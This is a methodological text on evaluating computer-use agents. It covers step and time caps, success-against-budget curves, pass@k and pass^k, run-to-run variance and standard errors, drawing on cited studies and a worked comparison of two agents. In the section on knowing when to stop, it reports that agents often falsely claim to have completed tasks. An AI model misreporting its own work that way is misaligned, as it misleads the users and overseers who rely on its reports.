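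Another approach is to check whether people can finish the tasks within the limit. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with pop-ups, delays and other disruptions, and allowed 10 steps per run. In a pilot, people attempted a sample of the disrupted tasks and finished all of them within that limit. The paper acknowledges that the limit excludes longer tasks that span several pages or apps.

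A pilot with people shows that a task is possible within the cap, but agents usually need more steps than people do. This matters especially in a test of disruptions, because closing a pop-up takes a step. If the cap is 10 steps, an agent that needs nine on a clean screen and 11 on a disrupted one fails the second task only because it runs out of steps. Some of the drop in success that *RealGUINoise* measured may be due to the cap.

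A sensible rule combines a multiple with a minimum:

action cap = the larger of (minimum) and (multiple × reference length).

If the cap is four times the number of actions a person needs, with a minimum of 20, a task that takes a person four actions gets a cap of 20, and one that takes 15 gets 60. The evaluator can test this rule by running a different agent on a few tasks outside the evaluation, with a much higher limit. If many of its successes take more actions than the planned cap allows, the cap is too low. Using a different agent and different tasks keeps the evaluator from choosing a limit that happens to suit one of the agents being compared.

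When all the tasks are fairly short, a single generous action limit is easier to explain than separate limits for each task, and it does little harm. The comparison of A and B allows 60 actions for every task, which is at least three times the reference length for any task that takes a person 20 actions or fewer.

### What happens to runs that reach the cap

A strong agent with a generous step limit rarely reaches it. In Kumar and colleagues' main test, six of the 71 failed runs reached the 100-step limit. The team read through these six and found that the agent was stuck in a loop in four of them. In three, it kept reopening the same spreadsheet wizard about every 15 steps while switching between clicking, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it typed the same piece of code five times. The other two runs were still making progress when they ended.

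By contrast, Kumar and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached the same limit in 147 of 361 runs on the same tasks. Fifteen of those runs still passed because the machine was already in the right state.

These counts show how much a higher cap could possibly change. Let s be the success rate and u the share of runs that hit the cap without passing. If successful runs stay successful, then

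success rate with any higher cap ≤ s + u.

Kumar and colleagues' main agent solved 80.3% of the tasks, and 1.7% of its runs hit the step cap without passing, so more steps could raise its score to 82.0% at most. UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 31.3%, and 36.6% of its runs hit the cap without passing, so more steps could raise its score to at most about 68%. It would almost certainly fall far short of that, but its score is a much less reliable measure of what it could do with more steps than the main agent's score is.

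AppSim-Bench suggests that most runs that reach the step limit are stuck. Across 19 agents, 2,036 of about 10,600 runs used all 50 steps, and only nine of those 2,036 reached the goal. About 83% of them contained at least three identical actions in a row. Feng and colleagues point out that repetition doesn't prove an agent is in a loop, since it may have to press the same button several times. The nine successes also don't show how many of the other runs would have passed with 70 steps, but it seems unlikely that a large share were close to the goal.

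Some agents ran out of steps far more often than others. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 14 of 557 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 33, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 253. When two agents differ this much, the evaluator should look at a sample of the runs that hit the limit before concluding that the agent with more of them can't do the tasks.

Automatically stopping runs that look hopeless can save money, but the stopping rule can misjudge them. Kumar and colleagues tried a rule that detected repeated sequences of actions, and its results matched human reviewers' judgments on 12 of 15 long runs. It wrongly flagged an agent that was correctly formatting table cells one at a time. It also missed agents that kept switching between different wrong approaches, because they never repeated a sequence.

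Their more elaborate alarm, which also uses the model's reasoning and changes on the screen, didn't solve the problem either. They calculated that stopping every run when the alarm went off would cut the number of steps by 27% but lower the success rate from 80.3% to 72.3%. Such an alarm is useful for deciding when to call for help, but an evaluator who used it to end runs would be measuring the alarm as well as the agent.

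Evaluators can also end runs too early. In the smartphone study, Zhang and colleagues stopped about 40% of all runs, typically after four or five steps, when they saw a problem that the agent couldn't get past. This made sense because they mainly wanted to find out why agents fail. But when comparing two agents, an evaluator might give up sooner on the one they expect to do worse. It's safer to let every run continue to the cap, or at least to write down in advance what justifies stopping one early.

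### Knowing when to stop

Strong agents usually fail by stopping too soon rather than by reaching the cap. In Kumar and colleagues' test, the agent reported that it had done the task in 64 of its 71 failures. It made 331 such reports in total, and 267 of them (80.7%) were correct.

The reports became less reliable as runs got longer. Those made within the first 10 steps were correct 88% of the time, but those made after more than 50 steps were correct only 41% of the time. Another 23 successful runs had no such report. Most of these were probably the 20 runs in which the agent correctly refused an impossible task.

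Han and colleagues tried to prevent false reports of completion by adding a module that lists what must be visible on the screen before the agent may stop. A second check by a model must also pass. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 100-step cap, the number of false reports fell from 105 to 91, but 92% of the remaining failures still ended with a false report.

Such checks use up actions, so a tight cap can make a careful agent look worse than a careless one. With Gemini 3 Flash, the module lowered the success rate from 66.0% to 63.1% under a 50-step limit but raised it from 67.3% to 68.8% under a 100-step limit. These differences amount to about ten and five tasks, so chance may explain some or all of them. But the tighter limit could plausibly have contributed, because adding the module to a basic version of the harness raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 on a smaller set of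 60 tasks.

Agents can also make the opposite mistake of continuing after they reach the goal. Suppose an agent sets the calendar to start on Monday, saves the change, and then keeps opening and closing the preferences window until it reaches the cap. The setting is right, but the agent never reports that it has finished.

Benchmarks differ in how they score a run that meets the task's conditions but reaches the step limit before the agent declares the task complete. MobileBench-OL (Wu et al.) counts it as a failure, labelled "overdue termination", because the agent must also issue a "Complete" action after meeting the conditions. AppSim-Bench checks the outcome instead, so such a run can pass.

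The choice can decide which agent wins. These are results for two agents on MobileBench-OL's 340 tasks in less common apps:

| Agent | Met the conditions and stopped | Met the conditions but hit the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | 33.5% | 0.0% | 33.5% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 32.9% | 6.5% | 39.4% |

Mobile-Agent-V2 is slightly ahead if the agent has to stop by itself, but UI-TARS-7B leads by almost six points if reaching the goal is enough. The second count may slightly overstate success, because the conditions only had to be met during the run, and an agent that continued could have undone its work afterwards.

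There are good arguments for both rules. A user who comes back to find the calendar changed has what they asked for. But a user who is waiting for the agent doesn't know it has finished, and pays for every extra step. Continuing can also do damage, since an agent that doesn't notice its order went through may place another one.

For A and B, the evaluator scores the state the agent left at the cap, as the rules for reruns already require. If that state is correct, the run passes, whether or not the agent reported that it was done. If the agent ordered two items instead of one, the state is wrong and the run fails. The verdict therefore depends on what the agent did to the machine, which the evaluator can check. The evaluator should separately list the number of runs that passed without such a report, so that readers who want a stricter rule can subtract them.

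Two kinds of task need an exception. If the user asked for information, such as the price of a flight, an agent that never gives an answer has failed, even if the price is on the screen. An agent also fails an impossible task if it keeps acting until it reaches the cap, because it hasn't told the user that the task can't be done.

### Why a time cap measures more than the agent

A time cap stops runs that an action cap would not, such as those where the model has stopped responding or the agent keeps waiting for a page that never loads. But run time also depends on how busy the model provider's servers are, how fast the network is and what computer the evaluator uses.

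Suppose the model takes 4 seconds to choose each action, and the environment takes 2 seconds to carry it out and return a screenshot. A run of 60 actions then takes 360 seconds, well within a time cap of 600 seconds. If the model slows to 9 seconds per action on a busy afternoon, each action takes 11 seconds in total, and the harness stops the same agent after 54 actions, six fewer than before.

In general, the number of complete actions that fit into a run is

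actions available = the smaller of (action cap) and (time cap ÷ (model time + environment time)), rounded down.

With a cap of 60 actions and 600 seconds, an agent that averages more than 10 seconds per action cannot use all 60 actions before time runs out.

Delays of this size can occur in practice. When Kumar and colleagues ran 34 virtual machines at once, the median time for a model call rose from 6.8 to 7.6 seconds. With 2 seconds of environment time, each action would take 9.6 seconds instead of 8.8, close to the point where a 600-second cap starts to cut runs short. An evaluator who ran more machines in parallel to finish sooner could therefore lower the agent's score.

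The average also doesn't show that steps can get slower during a run. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because many harnesses send the model the whole history of the run at each step. If model time rose steadily from 4 to 12 seconds over 60 actions, the run would take 600 seconds, compared with 360 at its starting pace. A time cap that looks generous after a few short test runs can therefore cut off long ones.

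The evaluator's own set-up matters just as much. The fastest configuration in the smartphone study took 22.5 seconds per step, and about half of that time was unrelated to the model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to running a simulated phone on a laptop. Fixed pauses also add time, such as the 3 seconds that MobileBench-OL's harness waits after every action, which would add three minutes over 60 actions. XLANG Lab adjusted the pauses between actions to the type of rented machine it used, so the same agent could take different amounts of time on two OSWorld set-ups.

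To compare abilities, evaluators should set the time cap high enough that only a stalled run reaches it. They can time some full-length runs at a busy hour and allow at least twice as long. Alternating runs of agents A and B helps here, as it does on live websites, although the two agents may use providers with different busy hours.

A strict time cap is the right test when speed is a real requirement. For example, a company that wants an agent to fill in forms while a customer waits on the phone may have no use for a form completed after five minutes. Delays from slow servers should count in this test, because they are part of the service the company would be buying. Evaluators should report the cap, the provider and the time of day, because the result applies to a particular service under particular conditions.

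### Fixing the cap and showing the whole curve

An evaluator who has seen that agent A loses at 30 actions and wins at 60 can decide which agent wins by choosing the cap, so the evaluator should write down the main cap and the rules for counting actions before the first run. Results at other caps are still useful, and are best presented as a *success-against-budget curve*, which shows the success rate for every possible number of actions.

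The evaluator doesn't need a new set of runs for each point. For n runs with the highest cap, the success rate at a smaller budget b is roughly

S(b) = (number of runs that passed and ended within b actions) / n.

Kumar and colleagues' figures for 15, 50 and 100 steps form a curve of this kind. It can only rise or stay level, because a run that succeeded within 15 steps also succeeded within 50. When each cap has its own runs, chance can make the curve fall. In Han and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash passed 69.2% of the office tasks with 50 steps and 64.9% with 100.

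The formula misses runs that had reached the goal by action b but hadn't stopped yet. To include them, the harness can save a copy of the machine after, for example, 30 actions and run the checker on that copy later. The evaluator can then score A and B at 30 actions by the same rule as at 60. With this method, the curve can fall slightly if an agent undoes its own work between 30 and 60 actions.

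All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way whatever the cap. This assumption fails if the harness shows the model how many actions it has left, since a model with five remaining may skip a check it would otherwise make. In that case, each cap needs its own runs, and both agents should receive the same information.

Some evaluators prefer a single number that combines success and efficiency. Abhyankar and colleagues propose a weighted efficiency score, in which a success counts for less if the agent took a long route:

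WES⁺ = average over all tasks of r × (reference length / agent's steps),

where r is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A task that takes a person six steps and the agent 12 therefore counts as half a success. In the 2025 results, UI-TARS-1.5 had a slightly higher success rate than Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, at 42.5% against 41.4%. But its weighted score was lower, at 23.7% against 28.2%, because it took more steps to get there.

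The second half of the score penalises long failures:

WES⁻ = −average over all tasks of (1 − r) × (agent's steps / cap).

The penalty for a failure depends on the step cap. An agent that fails after 40 steps loses 0.8 points with a cap of 50 and 0.4 with a cap of 100. UI-TARS-1.5 had a cap of 100 and Agent S2 had a cap of 50, so their penalties aren't comparable. Abhyankar and colleagues consider it fairest to use each agent's own cap, since a higher cap lets an agent take more steps. A and B have the same cap, so this issue doesn't affect their comparison.

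The weighted score also penalizes every extra step, including one where an agent checks that it saved the file. A curve avoids this by letting readers decide how many actions they would accept. It takes up more space than a single number, but a small table with four or five budgets is enough for two agents.

Alongside the curve, the evaluator should report the share of each agent's runs that hit the action cap, the share that hit the time cap, and how many of those runs passed. A higher action cap would make little difference to A's score if hardly any of its runs reached 60 actions. But if a fifth of B's runs did, B might have scored above 65% with a higher cap, and the evaluator should say so before declaring A the better agent.

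## Running each task several times

With 60 actions allowed, agent A passed 204 of its 300 runs and agent B passed 195. The three verdicts on a task often differed. This is how the 100 tasks divide by the number of runs each agent passed:

| Agent | All three runs | Two runs | One run | No runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 6 | 3 | 31 |

Agent A had mixed results on 26 tasks and agent B on only nine. After a single run of each task, the evaluator couldn't have distinguished these tasks from those an agent always passes or always fails.

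### Why identical runs end differently

A language model produces its output one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should give the same output.

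Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different outputs for the same input. Computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Model servers divide the work among many processors and handle several requests at once, so this order can change from one request to the next. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, ran the same model at temperature 0 in two set-ups that differed only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. On 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one first attempt passed and the other failed.

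The screen a GUI agent sees also varies between runs. *GUI-HARVEST* compares two clean resets of the same desktop, a minute apart, and even the first screenshots differ, for example because the clock has changed or a notification has appeared. During a run, a window may load slowly or an unrelated dialog may take the keyboard focus, so the same action can have a different result. In one pair of runs, the agent took the same first four steps, diverged at the fifth and got opposite scores. Across six models, between 11.8% and 20.4% of OSWorld tasks scored zero in at least one of three runs and above zero in another.

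Ambiguous instructions add to the variation. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) describes an OSWorld task that asks for a note reading "APP" on a slide. This could mean a comment or the speaker notes, but the checker accepts only speaker notes. Another task asks the agent to make Times New Roman the default font, without saying whether this applies to the open document or to all future ones. An agent that interprets such an instruction differently from run to run will sometimes fail the task even if it handles the software perfectly.

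Small differences then grow, because everything the model does depends on what came before. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces this in two runs of a programming agent at temperature 0. The model's output was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed. In a GUI, the equivalent might be opening a different menu, which leads to a different screenshot and a different next click.

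Temperature 0 delays this split but doesn't prevent it. For one agent in the same study, the median token at which two runs diverged was the 5th at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators summarise repeated runs with three measures, and each suits a different user:

- **pass@1** is the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. It matters to someone who gives the agent a task once and takes the result.
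- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, averaged over tasks. It matters to someone who can try again and can recognise a correct result.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged over tasks. It matters to someone who hands over the same job every week and doesn't want to check it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time.

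To estimate these measures, suppose an agent passed a task in c of n runs. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Then

pass@1 = average over tasks of c / n

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k).

For each task, the last two formulas use the fraction of all possible groups of k runs, out of the n that took place, that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). Suppose the agent passed a task in two of three runs, and k = 2. All three possible pairs of runs contain a success, so the task adds 1 to the total for pass@2. Only one pair contains two successes, so the task adds ⅓ to the total for pass^2.

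Applied to all 100 tasks, the formulas give these results:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@3 | pass^2 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68% | 76.7% | 80% | 59.3% | 54% |
| B | 65% | 68% | 69% | 62% | 60% |

A is better on average, but B is more dependable. Someone who watches the agent and can restart it after a failure would do better with A, which solved 80 of the tasks at least once. A company that runs the same jobs every night without supervision may prefer B. It failed 31 tasks every time, so a user can learn not to give it those, whereas a user can't know in advance whether A will succeed on 26 of the tasks. The next section covers the standard errors needed to judge whether gaps of this size could be chance.

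Pass^k can be calculated from the overall success rate, without counting, only for a single task or a set of equally difficult tasks. Anthropic illustrates the measure with an agent that passes 75% of the time, which gives 0.75³, or about 42%, for three successes in a row. For agent A, the same calculation gives 0.68³, or about 31%. The actual figure is much higher, at 54%, because most of A's successes come from tasks it passes every time.

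Using each task's own success rate has the opposite problem when there are few runs, because it overestimates the chance of repeated success. If the true chance of passing a task is 50%, the chance of two passes in a row is 25%. With three runs, squaring the observed rate gives 33% on average, while the counting formula averages the correct 25%.

The value of k also has to be the same for both agents. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 73% chance of passing it three times in a row, but only a 35% chance of passing it ten times in a row. If the evaluator counted only the tasks that each agent passed every time, an agent with ten runs per task would look less dependable than an equally reliable one with three. The evaluator also can't estimate pass^10 from three runs, because the formula needs at least k runs.

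For GUI agents, pass@k can exaggerate how much a user gains by trying again. The evaluator restores the machine before each run, but a user can't take back an email that the agent sent to the wrong person on its first attempt.

### Why best-of-n can't be compared with a single run

A *best-of-n* score counts a task as solved if any of n runs solved it, so it is the same as pass@n. B's best-of-3 score of 69% is higher than A's pass@1 of 68%. A reader who compared these two figures in a table would rank B first, although A is ahead on both pass@1 and pass@3.

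Extra attempts can raise an agent's score by much more than the gap between two agents. One programming agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%, but a pass^5 of only 15.5%. Extra attempts also help inconsistent agents more than consistent ones. With three attempts instead of one, agent A gains 12 points and agent B gains four.

Best-of-n relies on a checker to pick out the successful run, which a user may not have. A harness that tells the agent when it has failed also gives help that a user may not have. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues allowed up to five retries per task and told the agent only that its attempt had failed. Kimi K2.5's average success rate rose from 50.8% to 62.3%.

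Some agents make several attempts and choose one without seeing the checker's result. This is legitimate, but the whole process counts as one run, including the actions, time and money spent on discarded attempts. If agent A works this way and outperforms agent B, which makes only one attempt, the evaluator should also test B with the same number of attempts and the same selection method to find out whether A's advantage comes from its model or from the extra attempts.

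Running the whole test set several times and publishing only the highest total is a less obvious version of the same mistake. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% over ten passes in one harness, but its best pass reached 26.4%. Publishing only the best pass would have raised the reported score by 2.5 points without any change to the agent.

### What makes agents unreliable on OSWorld

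Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied repeated runs of GUI agents on OSWorld. With GPT-5, Agent S3, a harness for desktop tasks, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten. It therefore passed in some runs and failed in others on roughly 42% of the tasks.

They then looked for the causes by changing one thing at a time and running each task three times. These are the effects on pass^3, in percent:

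| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2 | 16.6 |
| | OpenCUA | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | GPT-5 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 35.5 |
| Clarified instructions | GPT-5 | 45.4 | 57.6 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2 | 67.3 |
| | Kimi K2.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |

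Deterministic decoding combined temperature 0 with a server set-up in which other customers' requests don't affect the rounding. It helped two models and hurt the third, but none became consistent. Qwen3-VL-8B still had a pass@1 of 29.3% and a pass^3 of 16.6%. Since the same input should now have produced the same output, most of the remaining variation probably came from the desktop. Making the agent follow one fixed plan in every run didn't reliably help either. It raised OpenCUA's pass^3 slightly further, to 18.8%, but UI-TARS-1.5-7B's fell back to 16.9%.

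The paper suggests that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen isn't quite what it expected. An evaluator shouldn't set the temperature to 0 just to make scores more repeatable, because this can change how well the agent performs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, one programming agent's score dropped from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. It's better to test each agent with the settings its users will have. Some models don't let evaluators choose the temperature anyway. For example, OpenAI's interface requires a temperature of 1 for GPT-5.

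The cosmetic changes were to the wallpaper, cursor size, icons, time zone and position of the dock (the bar that holds program icons). The "before" figures come from three runs on the standard desktop, and the "after" figures replace two of those runs with runs on altered desktops. The number of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed in all three runs fell by 20, which was statistically significant. For GPT-5 it fell by ten, which was not.

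Three runs on identical copies of a machine may overstate how reliably an agent will work on users' varied computers. An evaluator can allow for this by using the standard desktop for the first run of each task and two different altered desktops for the second and third. The comparison stays fair if every agent gets the same three desktops.

Clarifying the instructions had the largest effect, at least for GPT-5, raising its pass@1 from 57.6% to 68.1% and its pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%. On average, GPT-5 did better in a single attempt with clarified instructions than with the original instructions and up to five retries (64.5%). Retries helped Kimi K2.5 more than clarified instructions did.

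Removing ambiguity explains only part of these gains. A language model rewrote the instructions after seeing the code of each task's checker, so some of the new versions match the checker's quirks. One original task asks for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but its faulty checker accepts only three. The rewritten instruction asks for three, and the agent went from no successes to three out of three.

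Other rewrites made the work easier. One task asks the agent to add a researcher's Google Scholar details to a spreadsheet, and the new instruction includes the address of the researcher's profile, so the agent no longer has to search for it. The team did correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand. Twenty of these had made the task impossible and five had made it trivial, for instance by revealing the web page the agent was supposed to find.

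A final experiment used the clarified tasks and gave each agent advice drawn from its earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds of this, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi K2.5, but fell from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The advice relied on the checker's verdicts, which an agent wouldn't normally have. Still, the results for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 suggest how much an agent could gain if its notes aren't erased between runs.

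### How far the total moves

Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest set of repeated runs, though on programming tasks rather than GUI tasks. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Across combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one agent scored 19.8% in one pass and 25.2% in another. An apparent improvement of two or three points between single passes may therefore be due to chance.

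These figures don't transfer directly to GUI agents, because the spread depends on the number of tasks and how many of them the agent passes only some of the time. Guan and colleagues ran 278 of ComponentBench's short web tasks twice with four models, each in two set-ups, and found much steadier totals. The two totals never differed by more than 1.4 points, and the main rankings stayed the same. But part of the contrast comes from the smaller number of runs, since two totals will usually be closer together than the highest and lowest of ten.

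The total score can also stay the same when the outcomes of many individual tasks change. Working from screenshots alone, GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks (48) had a different outcome in the second. Since the total didn't change, 24 of them must have gone from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. Stronger set-ups varied less, and Gemini 3 Flash with browser tools had different outcomes on only 2.5% of the tasks. Most of the changes were on medium and hard tasks, and on tasks involving sliders or dragging.

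The same thing happens in programming. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one agent five times and found that its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100. But of the 32 test cases behind that score, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on 16.

A single pass through a large set of short tasks can give a decent estimate of an agent's average performance, but it provides little information about any particular task. To claim that agent A can rename a spreadsheet column and agent B can't, an evaluator needs to run that task several times with each agent.

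Reruns of selected tasks can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose the evaluator takes only the tasks that A passed the first time and runs them again. A's expected success rate on those tasks is

pass^2 / pass@1 = 59.3 / 68 ≈ 87%,

so it appears to have become worse. On the tasks it failed the first time, its expected success rate is about 27%, so there it appears to have improved. Nothing about the agent has changed in either case. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, observed this pattern in professional tasks that aren't limited to graphical interfaces. Where results varied, repeats of recorded successes tended to score lower than the original, and repeats of recorded failures tended to score higher.

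One set of repeated runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but not exactly how inconsistent, because the measurement is itself subject to chance. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks, it passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. Its results varied between pass, partial credit and fail on 25.3% of the tasks. When they repeated the exercise on 50 of those tasks, that share rose to 46.0%.

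### Long tasks vary more

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, tested agents on 106 tasks in business software that runs in a web browser, such as programs for accounting or personnel records. Most tasks take more than 100 steps and use several programs. Each task has a list of checkpoints, and an agent can earn part of the score without finishing. These are the scores from three runs of two of the tasks, where 1 is full marks:

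| Task | Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff grievance | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.214 | 0.679 | 0.000 |
| Expense claim | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Expense claim | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Expense claim | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all of the grievance task except the part in an event-ticketing program in its best run, but passed no checkpoints in its worst. On the expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus did far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first run and far worse in the third, so a single run could have supported either ranking. Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how much results can vary between runs, so the cases don't show how often this happens. Across the whole set of tasks, taking the best of three runs raised the average partial score of four models by about eight points.

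Repeated runs vary more on long tasks because those tasks contain more points where a run can branch. An agent might start in a different program, misread a form or retry something that isn't going to work. If it spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar control, it may not have enough left to finish the task. The environment may also contribute. Shi and colleagues rule it out because they reset it before each run, but the screenshots in *GUI-HARVEST* differed even after a clean reset. The branching explanation holds whether the first small difference comes from the model or from the screen.

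When agents almost never finish a task, pass^k is close to zero for all of them and can't show which is better. The best agent on SaaS-Bench fully completed only 3.8% of the tasks. Each agent's average partial score, reported with its lowest and highest score on each task, is more informative in such cases.

### Setting up the repeated runs

Repeated runs should differ only in ways that the evaluator can't control or has planned in advance. Evaluators can easily overlook differences in machine capacity. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that changing only the resources available to the test machines moved scores on a set of command-line tasks by six points. If agent A's third run uses a smaller machine than its first two, some of the apparent inconsistency comes from the machine.

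*LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of GUI agents on older business software, handles resets and reruns carefully. But it includes only one run per task for each type of instruction, at temperature 0, so its scores don't measure how consistent the agents are. *PPT-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on PowerPoint tasks, runs each agent three times and reports how much the success rate, average score and number of steps varied. It also repeats the human baseline five times, which is useful because human performance varies too.

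It's safer to run all 100 tasks once before starting the second pass than to run each task three times in a row. Otherwise, one slow hour at the model provider could spoil all three runs of a task and make it look impossible for that agent. Both agents should also get the same number of runs on every task. Adding a fourth run only where the first three disagree gives those tasks an extra chance to pass, and the evaluator can no longer apply the formulas with a single value of n.

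After the runs, the evaluator can use the grid of verdicts to find bad tasks. Anthropic notes that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. Three failures are much weaker evidence than 100, but a task that both A and B failed three times is still worth checking. Tasks with mixed results are also worth checking, because the instruction may be ambiguous or, if a model judge gives the verdicts, the judge may be inconsistent. If a task is faulty, the evaluator should remove it for both agents and recalculate all three measures.

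## Deciding how many runs are enough and whether a difference is real

Agent A passed 68% of its runs and agent B 65%, and chance could have produced that gap in two ways. A's runs may have gone unusually well, so that repeating them would give a lower score. Or these 100 tasks may happen to suit A, while another 100 of the same kind would suit B. Running the same tasks more times reduces the first effect but not the second.

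### These tasks, or tasks like these

The evaluator first has to decide whether to measure how well an agent does on a fixed set of tasks or on the wider population of similar tasks. A company whose 100 tasks are the exact jobs it wants to automate needs the first measure, but most readers of a benchmark want the second. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US standards agency NIST, calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", according to the agency's summary, *New Report*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

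Much of the current advice on this comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. We can then calculate the uncertainty of a score in three steps. Let p be the agent's chance of passing a particular task.

1. The result of one run on a randomly chosen task varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder than others, which gives the *between-task variance*, the variance of p across tasks. And the same task can end differently each time, which gives the *within-task variance*, the average of p(1 − p).
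2. Averaging K runs of one task divides the within-task variance by K. It leaves the between-task variance alone, because all K runs share the same p.
3. Averaging over n separately chosen tasks divides the whole sum by n.

The *standard error* (SE) is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times. Its square is

SE² = (between-task variance + within-task variance / K) / n.

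For these tasks alone, the values of p are fixed and the first term drops out:

SE² = within-task variance / (K × n).

The grid of verdicts is enough to estimate both variances. For a task with c passes in K runs, the estimated within-task variance is c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)). With three runs, this is ⅓ for one or two passes and zero otherwise. Agent A had mixed results on 26 of its 100 tasks, so its average within-task variance is 26 × ⅓ / 100, or about 0.087. The 100 observed pass rates have a variance of about 0.160, but this includes noise from having only three runs per task. Subtracting that noise, 0.087 / 3, leaves a between-task variance of about 0.131.

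| Calculation for agent A's score | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Tasks like these, one run per task | 4.7 points |
| Tasks like these, three runs per task | 4.0 points |
| Tasks like these, endlessly many runs per task | 3.6 points |
| These 100 tasks only, three runs per task | 1.7 points |
| All 300 runs treated as independent | 2.7 points (wrong) |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. A's score of 68% therefore has an interval of about 60% to 76% for similar tasks, and about 65% to 71% for these tasks alone.

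The last row of the table shows the common mistake of putting all 300 runs into the usual standard error formula for a percentage, which gives √(0.68 × 0.32 / 300), or 2.7 points. That would be right for 300 different tasks run once each. But A passed 54 tasks in all three runs, and an evaluator learns very little from the second and third passes about how A would do on a task outside the set. Even running a single task 300 times would teach an evaluator almost nothing about any other task.

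The opposite mistake is to report only the run noise and let readers take it for the full uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for this reason. Wang also warns against estimating run noise from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, that estimate had about 500 times the variance of one calculated from the scores on individual tasks.

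### When these formulas are too optimistic

Miller's approach assumes that the tasks are independent draws, and they often aren't. If an evaluator writes five tasks around each of 20 spreadsheets, an agent that can't open one of the files fails all five. The remedy is a *clustered* standard error. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from each task's score, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total, and then calculates

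SE² = (sum of the squared group totals) / n².

The clustered formula adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them, so the standard error grows if tasks in a group tend to pass or fail together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

The formulas also rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators shouldn't rely on it with fewer than a few hundred data points, because the resulting intervals are usually much too narrow. Wang accepts a little over 100. The problem is clearest when scores are near 0% or 100%. An agent that passes 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero, which leaves no uncertainty about its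 true success rate. The *Wilson interval*, an alternative for percentages, is about 84% to 100%. With 100 tasks and scores near two thirds, the intervals for A and B should be roughly right, but it would be unwise to rely on a result that only just reaches significance.

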